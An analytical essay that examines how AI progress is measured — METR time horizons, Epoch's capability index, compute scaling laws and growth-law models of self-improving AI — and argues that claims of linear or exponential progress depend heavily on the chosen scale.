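The uncertainty in the horizon of Opus 4.6 matters far more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the others. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 took 8.7 index points per doubling if the horizon is 5.3 hours, but only 1.2 if it is 66 hours. The apparent change from 4 points per doubling to 3 could therefore easily be noise.

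METR's choice of tasks may explain why Epoch's launch figure was 5 points per doubling and the GPT-4 to GPT-5 figure is now 4. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, and GPT-4's was about 5.4 minutes if we undo the 35% fall. The same 23.8 points would then correspond to 4.7 doublings, or 5.1 points per doubling, so the change of tasks alone would have lowered the figure by about a fifth.

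METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Epoch scored Astra at 167 in September, 17 points above GPT-5. If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon doubled about 3.5 times from GPT-5's 214 minutes, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.9 points on the Epoch index. This is a rough check, since Faisal takes the figure from another news outlet and METR's new set includes much longer tasks than the one used to measure GPT-5.

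METR doesn't measure every model, so forecasters sometimes use the ECI to estimate the missing time horizons. These estimates depend on whether a doubling takes 3 ECI points or 5, and the difference compounds as the ECI rises. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, which is 7.5 points above Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, that implies a horizon of 34 hours at 5 points per doubling and 68 hours at 3. Over another 24 points, about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ratio between the two estimates would grow by a further factor of nine.

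Elasticity can't replace the conversion function here because it depends on where each capability scale places its zero. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to capability would be about 24 on Epoch's scale and about 8 in the paper's numbering. A meaningful measure is the percentage increase in the horizon per ECI point, which is about 15% if the horizon doubles every 5 points, or 19% if it doubles every 4.

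Elasticity does work for comparing the 50% and 80% time horizons, since both are lengths of time. METR reports very similar trends for the two, so the elasticity is close to 1 over the long run, but it can be quite different from one model to the next. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by 145% and the 80% horizon by only about 40%, an elasticity of less than 0.4.

### Landmarks, slopes and months of progress

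Claude Opus 4.5 came out three months after GPT-5. The two are level on the Epoch index, at 149.97 and 150.00, but Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's tasks is at least 37% longer.

This may be a measurement error, because a 37% longer horizon corresponds to only about 2 points and Epoch AI gives Opus 4.5 a 90% interval of 148.0 to 152.7. METR's tasks also likely favor Claude systematically, because they are mostly software work. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models do better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall capability predicts. A single conversion function can't be exact for developers whose models have different strengths.

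The two measures also agree only roughly on how much progress sped up. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in 2024, a factor of 1.95, while METR's possible change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time is a factor of 1.75. A later comparison by Epoch AI found that growth on the ECI nearly doubled, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by only 40%. If both of Epoch's figures were exact, each doubling of the horizon would have corresponded to about a third more ECI points after the change than before. The individual models above suggest the opposite, if anything.

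The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic summarised this as roughly two years of historical progress in one. Readers can follow that claim without knowing what a point on Anthropic's index means, because the unit cancels when one rate is divided by the other. But they have to accept that a point means the same at the top of the index as it did lower down.

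Opus 4.6 scored 5 ECI points higher than Opus 4.5, which is 4.3 months of progress at 14 points a year. Its METR time horizon was 1.3 doublings longer, which is 5.6 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Anthropic released the two models less than two and a half months apart, so both measures show a jump ahead of the trend, of similar size. The time horizon estimate is much less certain, since Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 allows anything from about two weeks to 16 months of progress.

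### Are the steps on the index equal?

Epoch describes its scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index, but says that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

Critics answer that the logistic curve creates the equal steps, much as the bell curve creates the equal steps of IQ. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each equal one unit of capability. But Epoch could have used the cumulative bell curve, which is also S-shaped and often fits test scores about as well. On that curve, the same three gains are 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49 units.

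This objection has limited force for the long trend. Each benchmark is most informative about models that score in its middle range, where the two curves have almost the same shape, and Epoch joins many benchmarks end to end. A different curve would change the distances between neighbouring models but would not turn several years of nearly linear progress into exponential growth.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Test makers design new benchmarks to separate the latest models. If two models score 20% and 80% on a new one, they may be far apart in capability, or the benchmark may have a steep slope. In Epoch's example, those two scores imply a gap of 35 index points on one benchmark and 13 on the other. Epoch can distinguish these cases only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. If the curves could take any rising shape,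 the scores would determine only the order of the models. Ho and colleagues mention that the weighting is also arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight even though the questions and answers are the same.

The ECI is therefore an interval scale if its assumptions about benchmarks are right, and perhaps only an ordinal one otherwise. The linear trend in ECI scores can still be useful for forecasting, but is weak evidence that capability itself grows linearly.

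### Are the hours equal?

A related problem with METR's exponential is that human working times may rise exponentially with task difficulty. For example, five exercises in a mathematics book might take a typical student 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. A student who masters one more exercise each term quadruples her time horizon every term, although she might describe her progress as steady. On this view, the exponential comes from how human working times increase with difficulty, and would appear in any steadily improving worker, human or artificial.

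Studies of human test takers give this some support. Their response times tend to be lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and in common models of those times, ability is a multiplying factor. METR also found that its own engineers did some tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the contractors it hired. Much of that difference came from knowing the code, so few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable.

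The length of a task therefore depends on who does it. If METR had timed people who were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. But experts may have a larger speed advantage on harder tasks. Suppose tasks that take a novice 1, 100 and 1,000 minutes take an expert 1, 40 and 250 minutes. The expert's time is then roughly the novice's time to the power of 0.8. Growth is exponential on both measures, but a doubling time of four months in novice time becomes five months in expert time.

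The complaint that a minor update can't outweigh all earlier progress applies to the horizon too. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon by 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would also be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is just as strange.

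The update would still be the bigger advance if we divided every horizon by ten to allow for real work being messier than METR's tasks, a common reason given for not taking the numbers literally. The gains would then be 43 and 29 minutes. Subtracting a constant from every horizon would leave the gains unchanged. The comparison changes only if capability is a curved function of the horizon, such as its logarithm, and then capability no longer grows at the horizon's exponential rate.

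People who favour hours have a good practical argument. Employers pay for work by the hour, and managers know what a four-hour task is, whereas an ECI of 150 means nothing without an explanation. Cotra calls human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. On this view, a worker who can take on eight-hour jobs instead of four-hour ones can do jobs worth twice as much, so it isn't a problem that the latest doubling added more hours than all the earlier ones combined.

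This supports using hours to measure the value of a single task, but it doesn't make hours a unit of capability. The wages for two four-hour tasks add up to eight hours' wages, but a system that can do four-hour tasks can't do an eight-hour task by doing two of them. METR likewise would count solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a long task has to be one that nobody can easily split up.

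A longer horizon on METR's tasks also does not translate directly into an ability to do longer jobs at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons, and those forecasters derive from ECI scores, greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can do inside companies. According to figures published by OpenAI, its coding agents in March 2026 completed 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By the autumn, the figures were 46% and 35%, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

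If we put these figures into METR's formula, treating the typical lengths as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the autumn, a doubling time of around five months. Both horizons are far below a working week, although the growth rate isn't very different. If we extend the same curves to shorter tasks, the 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to only 16. This fits Naam's complaint that at 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasters predicted. The calculation uses only two data points per date, which is very few, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

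### "Three times more capable each year"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the time horizon as capability itself. The paper argues that an economy built around growth makes advanced AI more dangerous, and part of its case is that AI is improving faster than people expect. Its evidence includes the seven-month doubling time reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025). From this it concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

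A quantity that doubles every seven months does grow by a factor of about 3.3 in a year and about 1,250 in six years. But the quantity here is the length of mostly software tasks that a model completes at a fixed success rate, and the paper gives no reason to think that capability is proportional to it. The paper says the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but even if it applied to all tasks, a 1,250-fold increase in task length would not imply a 1,250-fold increase in capability.

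The forecast thousandfold increase in the time horizon is about ten doublings, which corresponds to 40 to 50 points on the ECI, or roughly twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Someone could therefore describe the next six years of the trend either as a thousandfold increase in capability or as two more gains the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

O'Neill and colleagues use the time horizon to project that future AI will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, which implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. They also report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57% on a framework covering ten areas of human cognition, so by that measure GPT-5 is only about twice as capable.

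Their warning that society may underestimate the speed of AI development doesn't depend on either multiple. They could have written that the length of software task AI can complete was growing more than threefold each year, or sevenfold using METR's newer doubling time of 131 days.

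## Exponential inputs and linear results

AI developers multiply the computing power (compute) behind their systems every year, yet many of the systems' scores, including the ECI, rise in a roughly straight line. Sceptics about rapid growth often state this as a rule that AI needs exponentially more resources for linear gains. If capability depends on the logarithm of compute, the rule follows in three steps.

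1. Compute grows exponentially, so that compute = C₀·e^(at).
2. Capability = c + k·ln(compute).
3. Therefore capability = c + k·ln C₀ + kat.

This is a straight line that rises by ka every year. Any steady exponential growth in compute produces such a line, and faster growth only makes it steeper. If developers instead added the same amount of compute every year, capability would still rise, but by less each time.

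The second step needs evidence, and chess shows why it might be true. A chess program chooses its moves by looking ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game in which each player always has 10 possible moves. Looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six moves ahead means a million. Each further move takes ten times as much compute, so search depth rises with the logarithm of compute. If every extra move of depth adds about the same number of Elo points, the rating also rises with the logarithm of compute.

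### Five uses of computing power

Thompson and colleagues collected records on five uses of computers, some going back to the 1950s, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Measure of performance | Yearly growth in compute | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Variation explained (R²) | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 38% | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
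| Go | Elo rating | 95% | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | 51% | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 70% | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |
| Protein folding | match between predicted and real structure, out of 100 | 145% | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |

In chess, growth of 38% a year is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, since 10^0.14 = 1.38. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, the predicted gain is 34 points a year, and the programs actually gained 37.6. For weather forecasts, the same calculation gives a predicted fall in error of about 2.7 degrees between 1972 and 2017. The error actually fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0.

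These matches can't confirm the formula, because its numbers come from the same records. Deep Blue's engineers provide better support. When they planned the machine, they expected about 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed.

Compute is harder to separate from other improvements made in the same years. Thompson and colleagues point out that weather forecasters test directly whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast, which is good evidence that compute helps. But the effect of compute estimated from the fitted line also includes any gains from better algorithms over the same period. Chess algorithms improved a lot. According to one study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more compute.

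The protein result rests on five data points because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information about compute. In the oil data, BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold, or 5.3 tenfold increases. At 43 percentage points each, these should have added 228 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. The numbers are consistent only because Thompson and colleagues also estimate that drilling became 14 points harder every year, as the easy wells ran out. Compute and difficulty both rose steadily, so it is very hard to tell from the records how much each contributed.

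### What the output measure does to the result

Elo, the measure for two of the five fields, is already a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points to a chess program's rating, which multiplies its Bradley–Terry strength by about 4. Strength therefore grows exponentially when compute does, but with diminishing returns, because doubling strength takes about 3.1 times the compute. The square of strength fits the same games, but it would rise about sixteenfold with the same increase in compute, which is an increasing return.

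Felten defends Elo as the natural measure of chess skill in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. This is a good reason to describe players by Elo, but it doesn't show that each class is an equal step in anything except the odds of winning. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, a program needs about 6.7 times the compute to climb one class, however the classes are numbered.

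The other three measures have limits. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the forecast error by a third of a degree, nine more increases would bring it from 3.0 degrees to zero, and a tenth would make it negative, which is impossible, so the gains must shrink at some point. Chess has a limit too, because no program can improve on perfect play. Felten mentions an estimate that perfect play would be rated around 3,600, and the best program on his graph was rated about 3,400.

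The records don't even establish that the relationship is logarithmic. Economists usually assume that output is a power of each input, and Thompson and colleagues fitted that formula as well. It explains 92% of the variation in the weather data, against 94% for the logarithm. When the power is small, the two are hard to tell apart, because

compute^0.05 = e^(0.05·ln(compute)) ≈ 1 + 0.05·ln(compute)

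as long as 0.05·ln(compute) is small. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the left side rises from 1 to 1.41 and the right side from 1 to 1.35. But the two formulas imply different kinds of growth. With a logarithm, exponential growth in compute removes the same number of degrees from the forecast error every year. With a power, it removes the same percentage, about 1.5% a year at the fitted values.

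### Scaling laws for language models

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of a language model, or its loss, falls as a power of the compute that goes into training it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) works out what their exponents imply. The formula for compute is

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

so halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Halving it by adding training data takes about 2,000 times the data, and halving it by making the model larger takes about 8,000 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A later study, known as Chinchilla, found that each further improvement costs even more compute than a power law predicts. This could happen simply because the loss is approaching the floor set by unpredictable text.

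How fast the loss falls over time depends on how fast compute grows. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows about twelvefold a year.

Under the power law, a twelvefold increase reduces the loss by about 12%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.65, 2.34 and 2.07 in successive years. The yearly improvements are 0.35, 0.31 and 0.27, so progress seems to slow. But if we measure accuracy by the reciprocal of the loss, as Forethought does, accuracy rises from 0.333 to 0.377, 0.427 and 0.484, and each gain is larger than the last. The logarithm of the loss gives the straight line of the popular rule, but neither of these two measures does.

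Forethought argues that better algorithms haven't improved the way AI scales. They reduce the compute needed for every level of quality by the same factor, so each level still needs the same multiple of the compute used for the one before. This is right about the shape of the curve, but the reduction matters to anyone who can wait. If a level of quality needs ten times today's compute, it will need only 3.3 times today's compute after a year, and today's amount will be enough after about two years and a month. The multiple therefore applies only when both levels are reached with algorithms from the same date.

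Growth in compute also depends on money. Under Felten's version of Moore's law, computers become only 1.6 times as powerful each year, so developers who want four times the compute each year have to buy more chips or run them for longer. If they stopped increasing their spending and relied on Moore's law, effective compute would grow 4.8-fold a year instead of 12-fold, assuming algorithms kept improving at the same rate. A capability that follows the logarithm of effective compute would still grow linearly, but at 63% of its former rate.

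### Arguments from diminishing returns

Some people use these results to argue that AI can't take off exponentially. In his second post for CITP, Felten shows that computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. He finds it plausible that designing better machines follows the same pattern, though he says nobody can know for sure.

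Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, makes a similar argument about science as a whole. The number of scientists has grown exponentially for centuries, but he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. His explanation is that early researchers take the easy, important discoveries, and he supports it with a simulation:

1. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact from 0 to 100 and takes a random amount of effort from 0 to 100.
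2. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each has 100 units of effort to spend.
3. Each researcher chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for that effort.

On average over 100 runs, the first researcher has an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this decline exponential and concludes that exponential growth in resources just cancels it out, leaving linear progress.

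His numbers don't fit that description. The second researcher has 39% of the impact of the first. If the decrease were exponential, the third would have 39% of the second's 310, or about 120, which is half of what the simulation gave.

The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow almost exactly as the square root of the number of researchers, which would give 801, 1,133 and 1,387. Under a square-root law, if the total number of researchers who have worked in the field doubles every ten years, their combined impact doubles every twenty. Impact therefore grows exponentially, at half the rate of the number of researchers, until the good discoveries start to run out. The simulation supports diminishing returns but not linear progress.

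In a 2017 essay, Chollet described modern scientific progress as "measurably linear" and said that no complex system in the real world multiplies by a constant factor in every period. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that world economic output plainly contradicts the second claim. He broadly accepted that scientific progress has been linear in recent history, but blamed this on the way human institutions do science.

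Both observations can be true, because economic output and scientific discovery are different quantities. If important discoveries arrive at a steady rate and each one raises output by 2%, the number of discoveries grows linearly while output grows exponentially. Importance also has no unit. People can judge that physics did about as well in one half-century as in another, but they would need a way to add up discoveries to show that its progress was linear.

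The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the hypothesis relies on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who treats an explosion as the default. But rising difficulty alone doesn't determine the shape of progress, since research effort may also rise. Under Chollet's square-root law, ideas keep getting harder to find, but exponential growth in effort still produces exponential growth in results.

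*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a computational neuroscientist, applies the argument to training data. Suppose developers have already used 10% of all books and the internet. Using the other 90% would increase the data only tenfold. If performance follows the logarithm of the data, this would improve performance only as much as the last tenfold increase did.

The arithmetic is correct, but a reader objected that scaling laws describe particular algorithms. People learn from far less text than language models do, so better algorithms must be possible. The post also claims that exponential growth would require AI to face no constraints, but this is true only of growth that lasts forever. Logistic growth is nearly exponential while far below its ceiling. The important question is how high the ceiling is, and the same reader expected it to be far above human level.

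Other writers say that intelligence is the logarithm of effective compute. They point out that as compute grows, scores on one benchmark after another rise from near zero to near 100% along similar S-shaped curves, which are symmetrical only when the compute axis is logarithmic. One of them guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, so going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 such increases. He thinks this would take about two decades at the recent rate, and he expects growth in compute to reach physical limits along the way.

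Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a much lower estimate of about one human standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, per tenfold increase in effective compute, with large error bars. It compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take, and successive OpenAI reasoning models on programming and mathematics contests. At 15 points each, reaching an IQ of 1,000 would take 60 tenfold increases instead of 18.

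A critic of the logarithmic view replied that people design benchmarks so that current models neither fail completely nor get everything right, and that the curves might look the same at any speed of progress. A logarithmic axis may still be the most convenient one for comparing benchmarks. But an IQ of 1,000 would have no meaning in any human population, so we can't use either estimate to predict what a system could do after 18 or 60 tenfold increases.

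### From compute to consequences

These arguments often conflate three questions: how the input grows over time, how capability depends on the input, and how the consequences depend on capability. An invented example shows how they differ.

1. A developer quadruples its compute every year, at a constant price, and better algorithms make each unit do 2.5 times as much. Effective compute therefore grows tenfold.
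2. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to the system's score on a test.
3. Each 10 points triple what customers will pay for the system's work.

| Year | Compute bill ($ million) | Effective compute | Score | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 110 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 100 | 120 | 18 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,000 | 130 | 54 |
| 4 | 256 | 10,000 | 140 | 162 |

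A critic and an investor can both read the table correctly and reach different views, because the critic compares exponential costs with linear gains in the score while the investor looks at revenue, which triples every year. To know whether the project makes money, the developer needs to compare revenue with the bill. The bill quadruples every year, so the project is profitable through year 2 and loses money from year 3.

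Suppose the test's maker now publishes 10^(score/10) instead of the score. The new score grows tenfold every year, so the critic can no longer complain of linear gains. But a system that scored 130 on the old scale still needs ten times the effective compute to reach the old 140, and its revenue still triples when it gets there. We can even leave the score out:

revenue = 2·(effective compute)^0.48

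This formula holds for every way of numbering capability, and so does the cost of getting from one named level to the next.

Changing each link alone has a different effect. If the developer only doubles its compute each year, effective compute grows fivefold and the score rises by 7 points a year. The score still grows linearly, but more slowly. Revenue, however, grows about 2.2-fold a year while the bill only doubles, because better algorithms provide more of the progress. If instead each 10 points added $2 million to revenue, revenue would also grow linearly, and the project would lose money from year 2.

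The third link can be weak in practice. Felten remarks that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing hasn't made people ten billion times happier, and he compares the resulting gains in health to his savings account. Forethought considers the opposite possibility, that financial returns grow faster than the resources invested, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. For this to happen in the example, with algorithms held fixed, every 10 points would have to multiply revenue more than tenfold. The example also leaves out any feedback from capability to research, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models.

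The same calculation can be done roughly with real figures. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a gain of about 13 points. If the METR time horizon doubles with every 4 to 5 points, that gain makes it six to nine times as long. This assumes that effective compute accounts for all of the gain, and it combines estimates from different years. If it is roughly right, the time horizon has grown almost in proportion to effective compute, although the index shows linear gains from exponential inputs. Employers might pay more or less than six times as much for a system that can do tasks six times as long, but neither the index nor the time horizon measures what they would pay.

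## Intelligence that improves itself: which growth law follows

If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, capability feeds back into its own growth, and the growth law depends on how strong the feedback is. In Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one, but Good doesn't say how much better or how long the work takes. Even if every machine is better than the last, capability could grow linearly or exponentially, or it could level off.

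In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that any singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He chooses general intelligence as the quantity, but that choice doesn't settle how to measure it.

### From a mechanism to a curve

A growth law gives the rate of growth at each level of a quantity. The usual choice for self-improving AI is dA/dt = kA^r, partly because one formula solves it for every r except 1:

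A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

Here A₀ is the starting value. The formula gives linear growth at r = 0 and quadratic growth at r = ½. At r = 2, it becomes 1/A = 1/A₀ − kt, so 1/A falls linearly and A becomes infinite when 1/A reaches zero. At r = 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

The exponent also determines how the doubling time changes. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is twice as long at r = 0, 1.41 times as long at r = ½, equally long at r = 1 and half as long at r = 2.

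To derive r instead of assuming it, a modeller has to write down and combine the steps of the feedback loop. Roth's toy model has two steps. An AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, so dR/dt = I, where R is all the research to date. Its intelligence depends on that research, so I = f(R), where f describes the returns to research.

If f(x) = x, then dR/dt = R, and both R and I grow exponentially. When Roth runs this case in discrete steps, intelligence doubles at every step, and after 1,000 steps it is a number with more than 300 digits. If f(x) = √x and R starts at 1, the solution is R = (1 + t/2)², so I = 1 + t/2, which grows linearly. Here a more intelligent system does research faster, but each further gain in intelligence takes more research, and the two effects cancel exactly.

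| Returns f(x) | Intelligence I | Accumulated research R |
|---|---|---|
| x | exponential | exponential |
| x^(2/3) | quadratic | cubic |
| √x | linear | quadratic |
| x^(1/3) | slowing, like √t | faster than linear, like t^1.5 |
| log x | slowing, like log t | slightly faster than linear |

In the last row, intelligence is still below 17 after a million steps, and reaching 30 would take about 370 billion steps. More generally, for any ε above zero, f(x) = x^(1−ε) gives only polynomial growth, while f(x) = x^(1+ε) gives a singularity. Roth concludes that an exponential explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns, which he thinks is unlikely.

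### Three replies to Roth

One reader asked why the graphs should show I. If a system that knows more can do more, R is closer to what most people mean by capability, and I is only the speed at which capability rises. In that case the right-hand column of the table is the relevant one, and even logarithmic returns give slightly faster than linear growth there. But growth changes from polynomial to exponential at f(x) = x in both columns, so plotting R instead of I makes progress look faster without creating an explosion. The same reader conceded that the logarithm of capability might matter most, and on that scale the top row becomes a straight line.

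The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned what "no diminishing returns" means. With f(x) = x, going from an intelligence of 1 to 2 takes one unit of research, 2 to 4 takes two, and 4 to 8 takes four. Returns are constant per unit of intelligence but diminish steeply per doubling. Christiano was the commenter who suggested that breakthroughs may raise efficiency by a fixed percentage, which he thought was also more common in practice. His example was semiconductors, where output and research spending have both grown exponentially, but output much faster. In Roth's terms, that is f(x) = x^α with α above 1.

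An example from Scott Alexander, quoted in Roth's post, works the way Christiano describes. An AI starts by making 40 breakthroughs a year, and each one makes it 10% faster. The first takes about 9.1 days, the second 8.3 and the third 7.5. Alexander calls this feedback loop exponential, but the waits never total more than about 100 days, however many breakthroughs there are. The AI's speed therefore follows a hyperbola, with r = 2. For exponential growth, each breakthrough would have to take 10% more research than the last, which would keep the waits equal.

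Roth conceded that such gains favour his exponential case, but they lead to a singularity, not just exponential growth, unless ideas also get harder to find.

Christiano also objected that Roth's AI never builds more computers. In many economic models, output is the product of capital (here, the number of machines, M) and technology. Suppose the AI splits its output evenly between research and building machines, so that M and R rise by equal amounts and eventually become nearly equal. With square-root returns, output is M·√R, or roughly R^1.5. Because the exponent is above 1, growth leads to a singularity, whereas the same returns give a straight line if the number of machines is fixed. Christiano accepted that this might take years instead of weeks, because the machines need raw materials.

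### What another measure does to r

The reader who preferred R to I was re-scaling the measure, because with square-root returns I is the square root of R. To see how re-scaling affects the growth law, suppose dA/dt = kA^r and we report C = A^p instead of A, with p positive.

1. By the chain rule, dC/dt = p·A^(p−1)·dA/dt = pk·A^(p−1+r).
2. Since A = C^(1/p), this equals pk·C^((p−1+r)/p).
3. The new exponent is therefore 1 + (r − 1)/p.

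The exponent's distance from 1 shrinks or grows by a factor of p, but its sign doesn't change. Taking a logarithm, B = log A, changes the equation more drastically, to dB/dt = k·e^((r−1)B). This is a power rule only if r = 1, in which case B grows linearly.

| r for A | r for A² | r for √A | Growth of log A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | −1 | slows down |
| ½ | ¾ | 0 | slows down |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | linear |
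| 2 | 1½ | 3 | singular |

A value such as r = ¾ therefore means little on its own. Someone else could describe the same progress with r = ½, or with r = 0.999 by raising the r = ½ measure to the 500th power. How close r is to 1 depends on the measure, so a value just below 1 doesn't mean that growth is almost exponential. But whether r is above or below 1 is the same for every power of A, and a singularity remains even if we measure progress by the logarithm of A.

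By contrast, exponentiating a quantity gives a faster growth law. If A grows linearly, e^A grows exponentially. If A grows exponentially, then D = e^A follows dD/dt = kD·log D, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives as an example of superexponential growth with no singularity. The paper suggests that such growth could arise if D is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log D because researchers learn a little from one another.

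### Proportionality, recalcitrance and reinvestment

Philosophers describe the feedback more generally, and their arguments also depend on how intelligence is measured. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers reconstructs Good's argument and identifies the assumption it needs, which he calls the proportionality thesis. In a later wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

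Intelligence grows linearly from one generation to the next if δ is a number of points, and exponentially if δ is a percentage. Chalmers's examples use percentages, which require intelligence to be measured on a ratio scale. The thesis does not specify how long a generation lasts, so neither reading determines how intelligence grows over time.

Chalmers thinks the most promising way to resist the argument is to deny this thesis. In one of his examples, a 10% increase produces only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. A system that starts at 100 would then never pass about 121. If the first two increases were the same but the next two were 3.3% and 2.5%, with each increase equal to 10% divided by the generation number, there would be no ceiling, although intelligence would take about 620 generations to double.

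The thesis could also fail because more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers. In that case, the feedback would depend on design ability, and a model of self-improvement should measure design ability instead of intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes the process as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power here is the effort that goes into improving the system, not the number of bits in Yudkowsky's definition. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The shape of the growth curve depends on how these two quantities change with intelligence, which the equation does not specify.

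- With constant effort and constant recalcitrance, growth is linear.
- If the system supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear again.
- If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, in inverse proportion, then r = 2 and there is a singularity.

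Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit, so it depends on the unit. If researchers spend ten years raising a system's score from 10 to 20, and another ten raising it from 20 to 30, recalcitrance is constant at one year per point. Measured in doublings, however, the first gain is 1 and the second is 0.58, so recalcitrance rises from 10 years per doubling to 17. People may therefore agree about everything that happened but disagree about whether AI is getting harder to improve. Bostrom does not define intelligence in a way that would determine which unit to use.

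His classification of takeoffs avoids the problem because it uses the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is the same on every measure that ranks systems in the same order. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement a system gets by reinvesting its improvements, and calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if each produces more than one.

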